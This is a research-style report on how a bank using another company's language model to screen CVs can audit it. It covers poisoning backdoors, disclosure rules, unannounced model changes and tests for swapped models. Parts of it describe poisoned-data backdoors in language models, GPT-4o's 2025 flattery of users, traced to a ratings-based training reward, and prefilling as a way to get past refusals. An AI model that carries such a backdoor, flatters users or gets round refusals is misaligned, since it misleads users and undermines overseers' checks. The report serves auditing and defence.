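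Many attackers don't control the training process and can only slip poisoned examples into the data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, covers cases where the model learns the rule for which inputs trigger the backdoor only from the labels on those examples. Anyone with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and get a working copy of the rule. So if a rule is too hard for a defender to learn from examples, the attacker cannot teach it to the model that way either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor of this kind that was both effective for the attacker and impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

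This result mainly helps a defender who already has examples of the trigger. The bank has none, and Kaneko points out that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different problem from detecting that a backdoor exists. The result also does not affect Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems, because their backdoors do not depend on poisoned labels.

In principle, then, a developer can know something about its model that no customer could discover by testing it through an API. But the theorems are about deliberate, concealed sabotage. The bank is more likely to suffer from an unintended bias, which nobody designed to escape detection. To measure how often auditors find hidden behaviour in practice, researchers plant it in a model and ask others to look for it.

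The bank may also be able to protect itself without detecting a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to inputs can neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are, but an attacker who knows what noise to expect can design a backdoor that withstands it. Their proof doesn't cover CVs written in ordinary language, though rewording each CV before scoring it might have a similar effect.

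### Explanations that fit equally well

An auditor with full access to an honest developer's model may still have to choose between explanations of its behaviour. Researchers often describe the mechanisms inside a model as circuits, small groups of components that produce a particular behaviour. To test an explanation, they can copy activations from one input, insert them while the model processes another, and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

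More than one explanation of a model's output can pass the same tests. Suppose a model contains two circuits, or groups of neurons, and each can give a CV a score of 6 by itself. Neither is more the reason for the score than the other. The steps of the computation can be ambiguous too. One rule might accept candidates who have a degree and either a licence or five years' experience. Another might accept anyone with a degree and a licence, and anyone with a degree and five years' experience. Both rules accept exactly the same people. In small trained networks, researchers have found several algorithms that perfectly matched a network's computation in intervention tests, and a single algorithm that matched several different parts of the same network equally well.

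This limit applies to the developer as much as to the bank, but the developer chooses which explanation to publish. If a low score can be explained by either gaps in employment or signs of parental leave, the developer would presumably rather publish the explanation about gaps.

The bank could test these two accounts against each other with a CV whose gap was due to military service, but this kind of test could not distinguish two accounts that differ only about activations. If two explanations agree about the result of every possible change, the bank may not need to choose between them. It could accept any explanation that predicts the model's behaviour well enough for the bank to correct it. An applicant who wants to know the one true reason for her score would find this less satisfying, but there may not be a single true reason.

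### The cost of finding a circuit

Finding a circuit can also take too long. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how the work grows with the size of a network. One of its problems is to find a circuit of at most *u* neurons that gives the same output as the whole network for a single given input. Trying every possible circuit is infeasible even for small networks. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ subsets of neurons, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

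Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard. Roughly, a shortcut that always solved it quickly would also solve thousands of other famous problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such shortcut exists. The problem is still hard when the network has only a few layers. Many related problems are also hard, and for many of them even getting reliably close to the best answer is hard. Some get harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input instead of one CV.

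The proofs are about multi-layer perceptrons, a simple type of network that is also a component of modern language models. They assume the researcher has complete access, so they apply to developers and outside auditors alike. A developer can run a longer search, but when the work grows exponentially, a thousand times more computing power adds only about ten neurons to the largest network it can search exhaustively.

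An easier question is sometimes good enough. Adolfi and colleagues prove that researchers can quickly find what they call a quasi-minimal circuit for a given input. This circuit reproduces the network's output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it, though it may also contain many it doesn't need. If a researcher switched off the network's neurons one by one in a fixed order, the score would start out right and presumably end up wrong, so at some point switching off one more neuron would make it wrong. By repeatedly halving the range, the researcher can find such a point among a million neurons in about 20 tests. The neurons still on just before that point form the circuit. This wouldn't give the bank a short explanation of a score, but it would identify a neuron that matters to that circuit, which could be a useful place to start.

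Hardness results of this kind describe the worst case, so they imply that any fast method will fail on some networks, but those networks may be very unlike the ones training produces. Finding the shortest route is also NP-hard, yet delivery companies plan routes every day, because most real maps are easier than the hardest ones mathematicians can construct and a slightly longer route will do. The same caution applies to the theorems about backdoors and black-box testing, which prove that some possible models would defeat an auditor but don't show how common such models are.

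Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis as a sensible start, because researchers don't yet know what makes some networks easier to explain than others. They also cite experiments in which different methods for finding circuits gave conflicting results, or found circuits that didn't behave like the full model. The bank can learn more about ordinary models from these failures than from the proofs, though the failures may partly reflect how new the methods are. If the methods improve and give consistent results on the models companies use, auditors could rely on them without a guarantee that they always work, as delivery companies do with route planners.

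## What developers disclose and what the law makes them disclose

The developer already has on file some of what the bank wants to know about its CV-screening model. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have tracked how much of this information companies publish. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers to give some information to the businesses that build on their models.

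### Scoring companies on what they publish

The first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about their flagship foundation models, which are large models that other products build on. The companies averaged 37 points, and Meta scored highest with 54.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition of the index. It has 34 indicators about the resources that went into a model, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about its use. One indicator covers the mix of languages in the training text, and another covers whether the company publishes the default system prompt for at least one of its services.

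The researchers contacted 23 companies, seven of which wrote reports on themselves, and compiled reports on six others from public sources. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies then saw their scores and could correct the record or publish more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Seven of the best-known developers (Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba) averaged 36. The scores are for models that were current in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Developers have since released newer models, so the scores are a better guide to how much a company usually discloses than to which documents a bank would find today.

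The average in 2024 was 58, but the drop since then is weak evidence that developers became much more secretive. The researchers kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several of the others stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for. The researchers also added companies, such as xAI, and had to compile reports on Anthropic and Mistral, which had written their own in 2024. Companies that write their own reports tend to score considerably higher.

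Some of the decline seems real. Meta and Amazon each wrote their own reports in both years and faced the same changes to the indicators, yet Meta's score fell by 29 points and Amazon's by only 2. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

### What companies leave out

Companies publish much more on some topics than on others. The table gives the companies' average share of the available points on each of nine topics, and what the bank could learn from each.

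| Topic | Average score | What the bank could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | Whether the model learned from much Italian text |
| Usage | 25% | How much people use the model, and for what |
| Impact | 29% | Which products and large customers rely on it |
| Acquisition of the training data | 31% | Whether the data includes licensed, customer or machine-generated text |
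| Risks | 32% | Which risks the developer considered and tested for |
| Capabilities | 40% | What the developer trained the model to do well |
| Release | 69% | How the developer handles new versions |
| Acceptable use | 69% | Whether the developer allows the screening of job applicants |
| Protections for downstream use | 75% | How to guard the tool against attacks |

Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on the properties of their training data. They didn't disclose its size, languages or subject matter. They also didn't give any outsider access to it or describe it well enough for someone else to reproduce it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for the resources behind their models. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data, although journalists have reported many licensing deals.

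Test results are easier to find but hard to interpret. Twelve companies published tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat them. None disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. If the questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memorization more than skill, and the bank has no way to correct for this. Only four companies both tested for risks before release and reported the results at release.

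Companies were most open about what their customers may do. All 13 companies published terms of use and a policy on permitted and prohibited uses. Wan and colleagues note that terms of use also help a developer defend itself in court. No company gave detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model. Some may not have these figures. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, say they lack key information from deployers about how deployers use the models.

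Every company published a log of changes to its model, but six published no policy on how they number, update and retire versions. Without such a policy, it is harder for the bank to know whether it is still using the model it tested.

Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's own choices matter more than industry-wide pressures, because companies in the same market behave so differently. IBM earned all 34 points for upstream resources, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose its upstream resources and stay in business. But IBM puts the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at only about $10 million, and the companies whose models probably took the most computing power to train are also the most secretive about how much they used. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars may have more to lose by helping its rivals.

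Customers may also influence what developers disclose. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on selling to businesses. One company that declined to take part said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies with business customers, but these three scores suggest otherwise. Thirteen companies are too few to show that customers caused the difference, but the pattern makes it more plausible that deployers can get information by asking. Bommasani and colleagues advise deployers to press for it when they choose a model and negotiate the contract, since developers depend on them for revenue.

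### Whether the answers are true and useful

The index measures whether a company has published an answer. The researchers did not inspect the training data or repeat the companies' tests, so a false answer could earn the same point as a true one.

A true answer may also be of little use. A company can earn a point by saying that it doesn't have the information and naming the supplier that does. If a contract forbids disclosure, the researchers generally award the point as long as the company says so clearly. These rules are fair to companies, but the bank still doesn't get the information. All indicators also count equally, so a company earns one point for disclosing an organisation chart of the team that built the model and one point for disclosing the mix of languages in the training data, which the bank needs far more.

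The index also doesn't cover what developers tell customers in private. A developer with a low score may give large customers detailed documents under a confidentiality agreement. A developer can score high without ever having tested its model on CVs, so the bank can't tell from IBM's 95 points whether IBM's model would rank Italian applicants fairly.

Even published information can be hard to find. For the six companies that did not write reports, the researchers searched for the information themselves and also used an AI agent, a program that can search on its own. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators for each company, and it missed information they had found on 8. It also returned irrelevant material, which took expertise to weed out. If specialists overlook this much, a bank's compliance team probably will too, so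 developers could help deployers by putting the information in one place.

### What the EU AI Act adds

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that most AI risk management was voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into law. The most relevant law for the bank is the EU's AI Act, which classes recruitment software as high-risk and places most of the duties for it on the "provider" of the finished system. Here the provider is the bank, even though another company trained the model.

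The bank must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that its system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security. Punzi and colleagues explain that the bank remains legally responsible for this assessment but depends on the developer for some of the evidence. The Act provides for information to pass from the developer to the applicant in several steps.

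| Document or duty | Who receives the information | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Annex XI documentation | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | The model and its training in detail, with the reasons for the main design choices |
| Annex XII documentation | Businesses that build on the model, such as the bank | The model, its development and the origin of its data in outline |
| Public summary | Anyone | The content that the developer used for training |
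| Written agreement under Article 25(4) | The bank | The information, technical access and help it needs to comply |
| Instructions for use | Deployers, here the human resources department | The system's purpose, accuracy, limits and output |
| Explanation under Article 86 | The applicant, on request | The system's role in the decision and the main reasons for the decision |

Under the two annexes, authorities can learn why the developer made its main design choices, but the bank is entitled only to an outline, even though it has to show that the finished system complies. The developer may also withhold trade secrets and confidential business information from the bank's version. The public summary gives the bank a general idea of the training data, but the bank can't use it to work out how that data affects a particular CV's score.

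To help developers meet these duties, the European Commission published a Code of Practice in 2025. It includes a Model Documentation Form, on which developers record details such as a model's intended purpose, its known limitations and what a business needs to integrate it. A standard form should make models easier to compare, but Punzi and colleagues find that the form largely follows the annexes, so the bank gets little that it wasn't already entitled to. The Code is voluntary, and developers that don't sign it can show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

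Article 25(4) looks more promising, because a written agreement could give the bank much of what Annex XII leaves out. The bank could ask for the results of bias tests, or for notice before the developer changes the model. Such requests have support in Recital 101, an introductory passage of the Act, under which downstream providers need a "good understanding" of the model. But the developer has most of the technical knowledge and usually the stronger bargaining position. A large bank might get good terms, while a small recruitment firm may have to accept the standard contract.

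Standard contract clauses could help smaller firms. The Act encourages the AI Office to recommend voluntary standard terms, but the Office had not published any when Punzi and colleagues wrote their paper. Other groups have drafted clauses, including a network of public buyers of AI that had the Commission's support.

Article 86 entitles the applicant, who comes last in the chain, to a clear and meaningful explanation of the main elements of the decision. The bank can tell her which criteria it gave the model, which facts the system extracted from her CV, how much the score counted and what the recruiter decided, but it may not be able to tell her why the model gave her a 6. The courts may have to decide whether that reason is a main element, and the question is likely to matter most when the recruiter simply follows the ranking.

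These duties start at different times. Developers of general-purpose models have had to comply with theirs since August 2025. The EU has since postponed the duties on high-risk systems, in amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. According to *The National Law Review*, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), those duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The bank can therefore ask for its Annex XII documents now and find out what is missing well before it has to prove that its system complies.

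### Three questions about a score

Punzi and colleagues studied what information a bank would need for its conformity assessment. The researchers and their partners at a bank first agreed on a common vocabulary and chose as their example a recruitment system that uses another company's model without further training. They then broke the relevant parts of the Act into 94 requirements, wrote 1 to 22 questions about each, and compared the information the bank would need with what the Act and the Code of Practice make available to it.

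Their main finding is that neither the Act nor the Code guarantees enough information for the assessment. They argue that access to the kind of detail in Annex XI would let downstream providers take the measures they need to comply. They based the finding on the text of the rules and did not ask developers for documents, so the study does not show whether a developer would share information that a bank has no right to demand.

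Three of their questions about scoring applicants show how far the documents could take the bank.

**Do the instructions for use describe the characteristics and limits of the system's input and test data?** Annex XII could help with part of this. If the developer's description of its data suggests that the model was trained on little Italian text, the bank can warn its recruiters and test Italian CVs more thoroughly. But the document won't show how accurately the model scores those CVs, so the bank still has to run the tests.

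**Which features of a candidate does the bank assume will predict job performance?** The bank knows which features it told the model to consider, but the model may also react to others, such as a gap in employment. An outline of how the developer built the model won't show whether it does. The full Annex XI documentation might not either, because the developer probably never decided how much such a gap should count. The bank can remove the gap from a CV and see whether the score changes. If it used an open model, it could also examine the model's internals to see which features affected the score.

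**What information and interpretability tools help recruiters interpret the output?** Annex XII doesn't require the developer to provide such tools. The bank could show recruiters how a score would change if certain facts on the CV were different. With an open model, it could also estimate how much each part of the CV contributed to the score. The language model's own explanation of a score may be unreliable, and another of the questions is whether the bank has considered this.

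So the documents the bank is entitled to would answer part of one of the three questions, and the authorities' version would probably add little on the other two. Punzi and colleagues have a better case for wider access on questions about how the developer built the model. One such question is whether another company's model might distort test CVs or introduce bias if the bank uses it to prepare them. The developer's reasons for its design choices could help the bank judge this.

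The bank can answer other questions only with the developer's continuing help. One question on the list is whether the bank has identified events at a supplier, such as model updates and service outages, that could cause errors. The bank can't learn about next month's update from a document it receives at the start of a contract. If the developer had a duty to give advance notice, the bank could repeat its tests before the new version scored any applicants.

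### What deployers ask for and what they use

The 488 questions come from a legal text and from discussions with staff at one bank. They show what a careful bank ought to ask, but not what deployers usually ask for, what they receive, or whether they use it. Punzi and colleagues leave studies with users for future work. The Transparency Index can't fill this gap either, because it covers only what companies publish.

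A survey could ask deployers of different sizes which documents they requested, which they received, and whether anything in them changed a decision. If large banks regularly get information under contract that small firms cannot, standard contract terms would help more than longer public reports. If most deployers don't read the documents they already have, developers should perhaps write shorter ones. The experiment by Erlei and colleagues gives some reason to worry that deployers don't use the information they have, since people who had everything they needed to pick the good AI systems still failed to use those systems for many of their decisions.

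Surveys would need to cover each role at the bank separately. Its software team may want to know about version changes, its compliance team about training data, and its recruiters about what a score of 6 means. One document for all three could easily be too technical for the recruiters and too general for the software team.

### How much developers should disclose

Developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy, including protecting trade secrets. Punzi and colleagues accept that limiting disclosure for this purpose may be proportionate, even though it leaves the bank with less evidence.

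This is a stronger argument against publishing information than against giving it to the bank in confidence. A customer that has signed a confidentiality agreement can learn which bias tests a developer ran without the developer's rivals finding out. Confidentiality has limits, since each additional customer adds to the risk of a leak, and some customers may be building models of their own. But bias test results would reveal much less about a developer's methods than its recipe for filtering data would, so the same rule shouldn't apply to both.

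Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from describing their training data, and mention that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. They add that publishing risk tests could expose a company to lawsuits from customers harmed by those risks. Companies understandably want to avoid such lawsuits, but that is a poor reason for society to let them keep the information secret, because the customers who were harmed are among those who most need it.

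Companies also cite security as a reason for secrecy. In 2023, Bommasani and colleagues noted that companies often said disclosure would endanger society as well as their market position. A detailed description of how a company guards its weights could help a thief. Yet 8 of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed what they do to prevent theft. Two of them, Anthropic and Google, had cited security as a reason not to answer other questions. Wan and colleagues think that disclosure at this level of detail does little or no harm to security. They haven't tested this, but it seems plausible for a general description. It would be less plausible for the complete results of a test for dangerous abilities, which might show attackers what to try.

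Privacy is a good reason not to hand over raw data. Training text can contain personal information, and some developers also train on what their customers type. Giving every deployer a copy would expose that information to many more organisations. The bank rarely needs a copy, though, because it could answer many of its questions with a breakdown by language and source. Developers can also summarise sensitive records, as Anthropic did when it published findings from an analysis of a million conversations with its models.

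Privacy rules also restrict what the bank can send back to the developer. The AI Act allows the bank to use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to look for bias, but only in exceptional cases and under strict conditions. One condition is that the bank must not pass the data to anyone else. If the bank finds a bias this way, it can't send the developer the records that revealed it. It could instead write and send fictional CVs that produce the same unfair scores, so the developer could investigate the fault without seeing real applicants' details.

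## What deployers can observe in the services they use

The bank can monitor how its CV-screening tool behaves without anyone's permission. It can score the same CVs every week and compare the results, and its recruiters may complain when a shortlist looks odd. Since 2023, several cases have shown the extent and limits of what users can learn about a service from its behaviour alone.

### Changes without notice

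*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. One task was to decide whether a number such as 17,077 is prime. In March, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 24.4 percentage points. In June, the same request made almost no difference (−0.1 points). For GPT-3.5, the effect rose from −0.9 to 15.8 points. A deployer that added this instruction to its GPT-4 prompts in March could still have been relying on it in June, when it no longer helped. Rerunning a saved set of questions was enough to detect the change, but it couldn't show what OpenAI had done to the models.

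In three later cases, the developers published accounts of what went wrong.

| What changed | When | Who noticed | Who found the cause | When the developer fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An update made GPT-4o flatter ChatGPT's users | 24–25 April 2025 | OpenAI, from user feedback and its own monitoring, by 27 April | OpenAI | Rollback began on 28 April |
| Three infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse | 5–26 August 2025 | Users, from early August | Anthropic, which began investigating in late August | 2–18 September |
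| Three changes made the programming tool Claude Code worse | 4 March–16 April 2026 | Users, soon after the first change | Anthropic | 7–20 April |

OpenAI didn't announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes the model's flattery to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It suggests that together these changes weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. Customers could notice the flattery, but they couldn't have traced it to a reward used in training.

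OpenAI had good results from its own tests and from a trial with a small number of users, but it had no specific test for flattery before release. Some of its expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, and OpenAI now says it was wrong to launch anyway. Late on 27 April it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version of the model. Someone who used ChatGPT on 23 April, 26 April and early on 28 April would have used three different set-ups under the same name.

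The Claude bugs of 2025 were harder to identify. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of requests, but this rose to 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers. On Amazon's cloud service, the bug affected at most 0.18% of requests to the same model. So two deployers could have run the same tests on the same model in the same week and disagreed about whether anything was wrong.

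By the 3/*n* rule, the bank would need about 375 tests for a 95% chance of hitting a fault that affects 0.8% of requests. It would also have to recognise the fault. Thai characters in the middle of an English answer, which one of the other bugs could produce, are easy to spot, but a score that is one point too low is not.

Developers can also struggle to detect such faults. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen the faults. Anthropic told customers on its status page on 12 September that it had identified the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025), more than five weeks after the first bug appeared.

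In 2026, programmers complained that Claude Code had become less thorough. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* reports that Stella Laurenzo of AMD analysed thousands of sessions and concluded that the model had been reasoning less deeply since the start of the year. Boris Cherny, who is responsible for Claude Code at Anthropic, attributed the changes mainly to product choices, such as a new default for how much computing power Claude uses on a task.

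Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later confirmed that the new default was part of the problem. It also identified a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep replies short, which made the model's code worse. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, and Anthropic took more than a week to find it. Laurenzo's analysis was broadly right, although the earliest change Anthropic identified came in March, not at the start of the year.

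Anthropic found the harmful instruction by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. The bank could test its own system prompt this way, but not instructions that the developer adds and the bank cannot see. The API was unaffected this time, so a CV-screening tool that called the model directly would have worked as before, but the bank's programmers might have had a month of worse results.

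Users quickly noticed some of these faults because they depended on the answers and tried things that no test covered. A programmer soon finds out when code doesn't run, but a recruiter may never learn that the best applicant missed the shortlist. The bank could partly make up for this by scoring a few hundred fictional CVs every day and investigating when the scores change.

### Which model is answering

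A deployer may also rent a model from a company that didn't train it and has reasons to cut costs. That company can store the weights at lower precision (quantisation), which makes the model cheaper to run but can change its answers. It can also send some requests to a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs" used in 187 academic papers. These are unofficial services that claim to offer models such as GPT-5. An audit of three found evidence consistent with false claims about the model at some endpoints, the addresses to which customers send requests. A bank is unlikely to buy from such a service, but it may still want to check a reputable one.

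*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test that compares answers from an API with answers from a reference copy of the model that the tester trusts.

1. The tester chooses 25 prompts and collects about ten answers to each from the reference model and ten from the API. Each answer has at most 50 tokens, which are words or parts of words.
2. The tester takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token.
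3. The tester averages these counts for pairs of reference answers (*a*), pairs of API answers (*b*) and mixed pairs (*c*), then calculates *a* + *b* − 2*c*. If both sources are the same model, mixed pairs should match as often as the others, and the result should be close to zero.
4. To see how large the result can get by chance, the tester repeats the calculation 1,000 times with both sets of answers from the reference model. If the API's result is larger than 95% of these, the tester concludes that the API is serving something different.

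Suppose that two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two API answers also match at 12, and a reference answer and an API answer match at only 9. The result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If chance alone rarely produces more than 2, the API fails the test.

The cut-off in the last step means a faithful API fails 5% of the time, so a bank that ran the test every week would get two or three false alarms a year. The test also misses some real changes. When Gao and colleagues tried it on models they had quantised or watermarked (altered so that their text carries a hidden pattern), its median detection rate was 77.4%. In a harder version of the test, it always detected the replacement of one model by another, except when both models came from Meta's Llama family, where the rate could be as low as about 75%.

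Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, compared with the one or two expected by chance. Some differed more from Meta's weights than a different model would have.

The bank can't tell from a failed test why the answers differ. The host may have quantised the model, fine-tuned it or got a setting wrong. The bank can't tell whether CV scores have become worse either, although it could make the comparison more relevant by using its own CV prompts. A difference may be innocent, because companies run models on different software. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that this can make copies of the same model differ considerably, even at a reputable host. It also found that, on smaller models, the test detected quantisation less than 20% of the time and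 usually about 5%, which is no better than its rate of false alarms.

A host could also replace the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this that needs the claimed model's weights. The tester uses them to calculate how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. Honest hosts use different settings, which make the whole batch of answers more or less surprising, so the tester first adjusts for this overall shift. The tester then counts the answers that still stand out and compares that number with the number expected under honest settings.

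With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. In 13 of 16 set-ups where a host replaced 10% of answers, it detected the replacement at least 69% of the time. Two earlier tests, one adapted from Gao and colleagues, detected none of the replacements on which the company compared the tests. But in one set-up, where 10% of answers came from the model's previous release on the developer's own platform, the company's test never detected the replacement. It did so 69% of the time when another host supplied the answers from that release. The company was evaluating its own method, but even its results suggest that an old version of the right model can be harder to detect than a different model.

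The bank also has to decide what counts as a difference. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) compared two ways of scoring answers. The first used a classifier trained to tell models apart, and it was mostly unaffected by harmless changes such as an added system prompt. The second measured how likely the claimed model was to produce the answers, and it flagged every session where the host had changed only the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. An accountant checking an invoice would prefer the first, but the team responsible for the shortlist may prefer the second, because a different temperature could change who gets an interview.

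If the model is closed, the bank can compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's official API. But it can compare the developer's answers only with its own earlier records. These can show that the model has changed since last month, but not whether last month's model was the one the developer had advertised.

### What the API leaves out

Many of these checks would be easier if APIs returned more than text. If they also returned the probability of each possible next token, the bank could see a score drifting down before it changed from 6 to 5. *API-TAIL* doesn't require these probabilities, nor does it require hosts to apply the settings in a request. However, its main validity tests excluded ten endpoints that ignored the temperature setting, used heavily compressed weights or openly added their own system prompt.

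Developers differ in how much of a model's written reasoning they return. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning and showed ChatGPT users a summary. DeepSeek's API returned the full reasoning of its R1 model in January 2025. Anthropic also returned Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in full, but began summarising longer reasoning with Claude 4 in May 2025. Developers worry that rivals will train their own models on the full reasoning. A summary gives the bank less to check, though even the full text may not reflect how the model arrived at a score.

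Some APIs let a deployer write the beginning of the model's answer, a technique called prefilling. The bank could begin the answer with "Score:" to see what score the model gives without reasoning first, then compare it with the usual score. Attackers can use the same technique to get past a refusal. Anthropic's API allowed prefilling for years but stopped supporting it with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A bank that builds its checks around such a feature may lose them when it moves to a newer model.

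### Testing where the model is used

None of this matters much if the bank can establish that the scores are good. Perhaps the bank should test the tool on its own applicants and worry less about what is inside the model.

A small local test can find serious faults. An emergency call centre in Ohio introduced software that uses a Microsoft service to translate text messages in 55 languages. The staff had no evaluation data from the vendor and no access to the model or its training data. In *LLMs in the Real World*, Court, Downing and Elsner (2026) describe a visit in September 2025 with two colleagues who spoke Arabic and Nepali. Both colleagues had problems when they tried the kinds of messages people really send.

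The system was supposed to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, which Arabic speakers rarely use in text messages. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most Nepali speakers in the area text in Latin letters. The dispatchers typically couldn't read the original messages, so they might not have spotted a bad translation. Nobody measured a failure rate during the visit, but faults this basic can be found without one. Two people who knew how their communities write found these in an afternoon or less, though nobody had told the call centre about them.

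The best-known precedent with numbers is a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which supplies software for patient records, sold it to hospitals. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured how often it gave a higher risk score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. The figure was 63%, compared with the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported and the 50% that guessing would achieve. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

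The researchers needed the model's scores and the patients' records, which showed who had developed sepsis, but they didn't need to see inside the model. The bank has the scores but doesn't know how the people it rejected would have done in the job. It could interview a random sample of low-scoring applicants, or ask experienced recruiters to rate CVs without seeing the scores. Both would take time, and recruiters may share the model's biases.

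In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance to banks on model risk, which covered models bought from vendors. The regulators accepted that a bank might not see a vendor's code, and in that case expected it to rely more on testing how the outputs respond to changes in the inputs and on comparisons with other models. Under UK rules that took effect in May 2024, banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements are also expected to validate their own use of a vendor's model and monitor the results. Supervisors wrote these rules mainly with financial models in mind, but the same checks would suit a CV-screening tool.

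So testing in use can be enough for some decisions. A hospital that learns its alarm misses two-thirds of cases can switch it off without knowing the cause, and the bank can stop using a tool that marks down graduates of one college. The bank needs to know the cause if it wants to repair the tool or predict which other applicants the fault affects. Test results are also less reassuring when the model can change overnight, as ChatGPT's did in April 2025.

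### Explanations passed along a supply chain

If the bank does need the cause, it could ask each supplier to explain its part of the system and combine the answers. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when companies do this. In one example, one company's tool reads scanned documents, another's extracts facts, a third's predicts a candidate's quality, and a fourth's makes a hiring recommendation.

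Each company explains its model by estimating how much a small change in each input would change the output. The next company multiplies these estimates by its own. If an extra year of experience adds 2 points to a quality rating, and each point of quality adds 3 points to the final score, the extra year raises the final score by 6 points.

The errors multiply too. If three companies each overestimate their effect by 10%, the combined estimate is 33% too high, because 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.331. Hopkins and colleagues prove more generally that when the errors are random, the error in the final explanation can grow exponentially with the number of companies in the chain, and that this bound is tight. The proof assumes that the models respond smoothly to very small changes in their inputs, which fits a number such as years of experience better than the wording of a CV.

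They then simulated chains of small neural networks with 12 inputs each. As the chains became longer or had more suppliers at each stage, the combined explanations diverged further in direction from explanations computed on the whole system. A person who followed the combined explanation would also have had to change more to get a different decision. For example, an applicant might spend a year on a qualification when a smaller step would have been enough. The networks were far simpler than language models and learned from artificial data, so the simulations show that the problem can arise but not how large it would be at the bank.

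The bank can avoid the chain by running its own ablation tests on the whole system. Hopkins and colleagues assume companies would rarely do this because their method can take hundreds or thousands of queries per explanation. Testing every applicant this way could be expensive, but testing a complaint or a sample of decisions seems affordable. If a CV contains 20 relevant facts, removing each one in turn and scoring every version ten times takes 200 runs.

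This shows the bank which facts affected the final score, but not which component was responsible. Neumann and Singh make the same point about testing any application as a whole, since the tester sees the outcome but not how it was produced. The bank can recover some of the detail by saving the output of each stage it controls. If the extracted facts are correct and the score is still odd, the fault is probably in the scoring. The bank can't do this inside the developer's service, where a hidden filter and the model may both have affected the answer.

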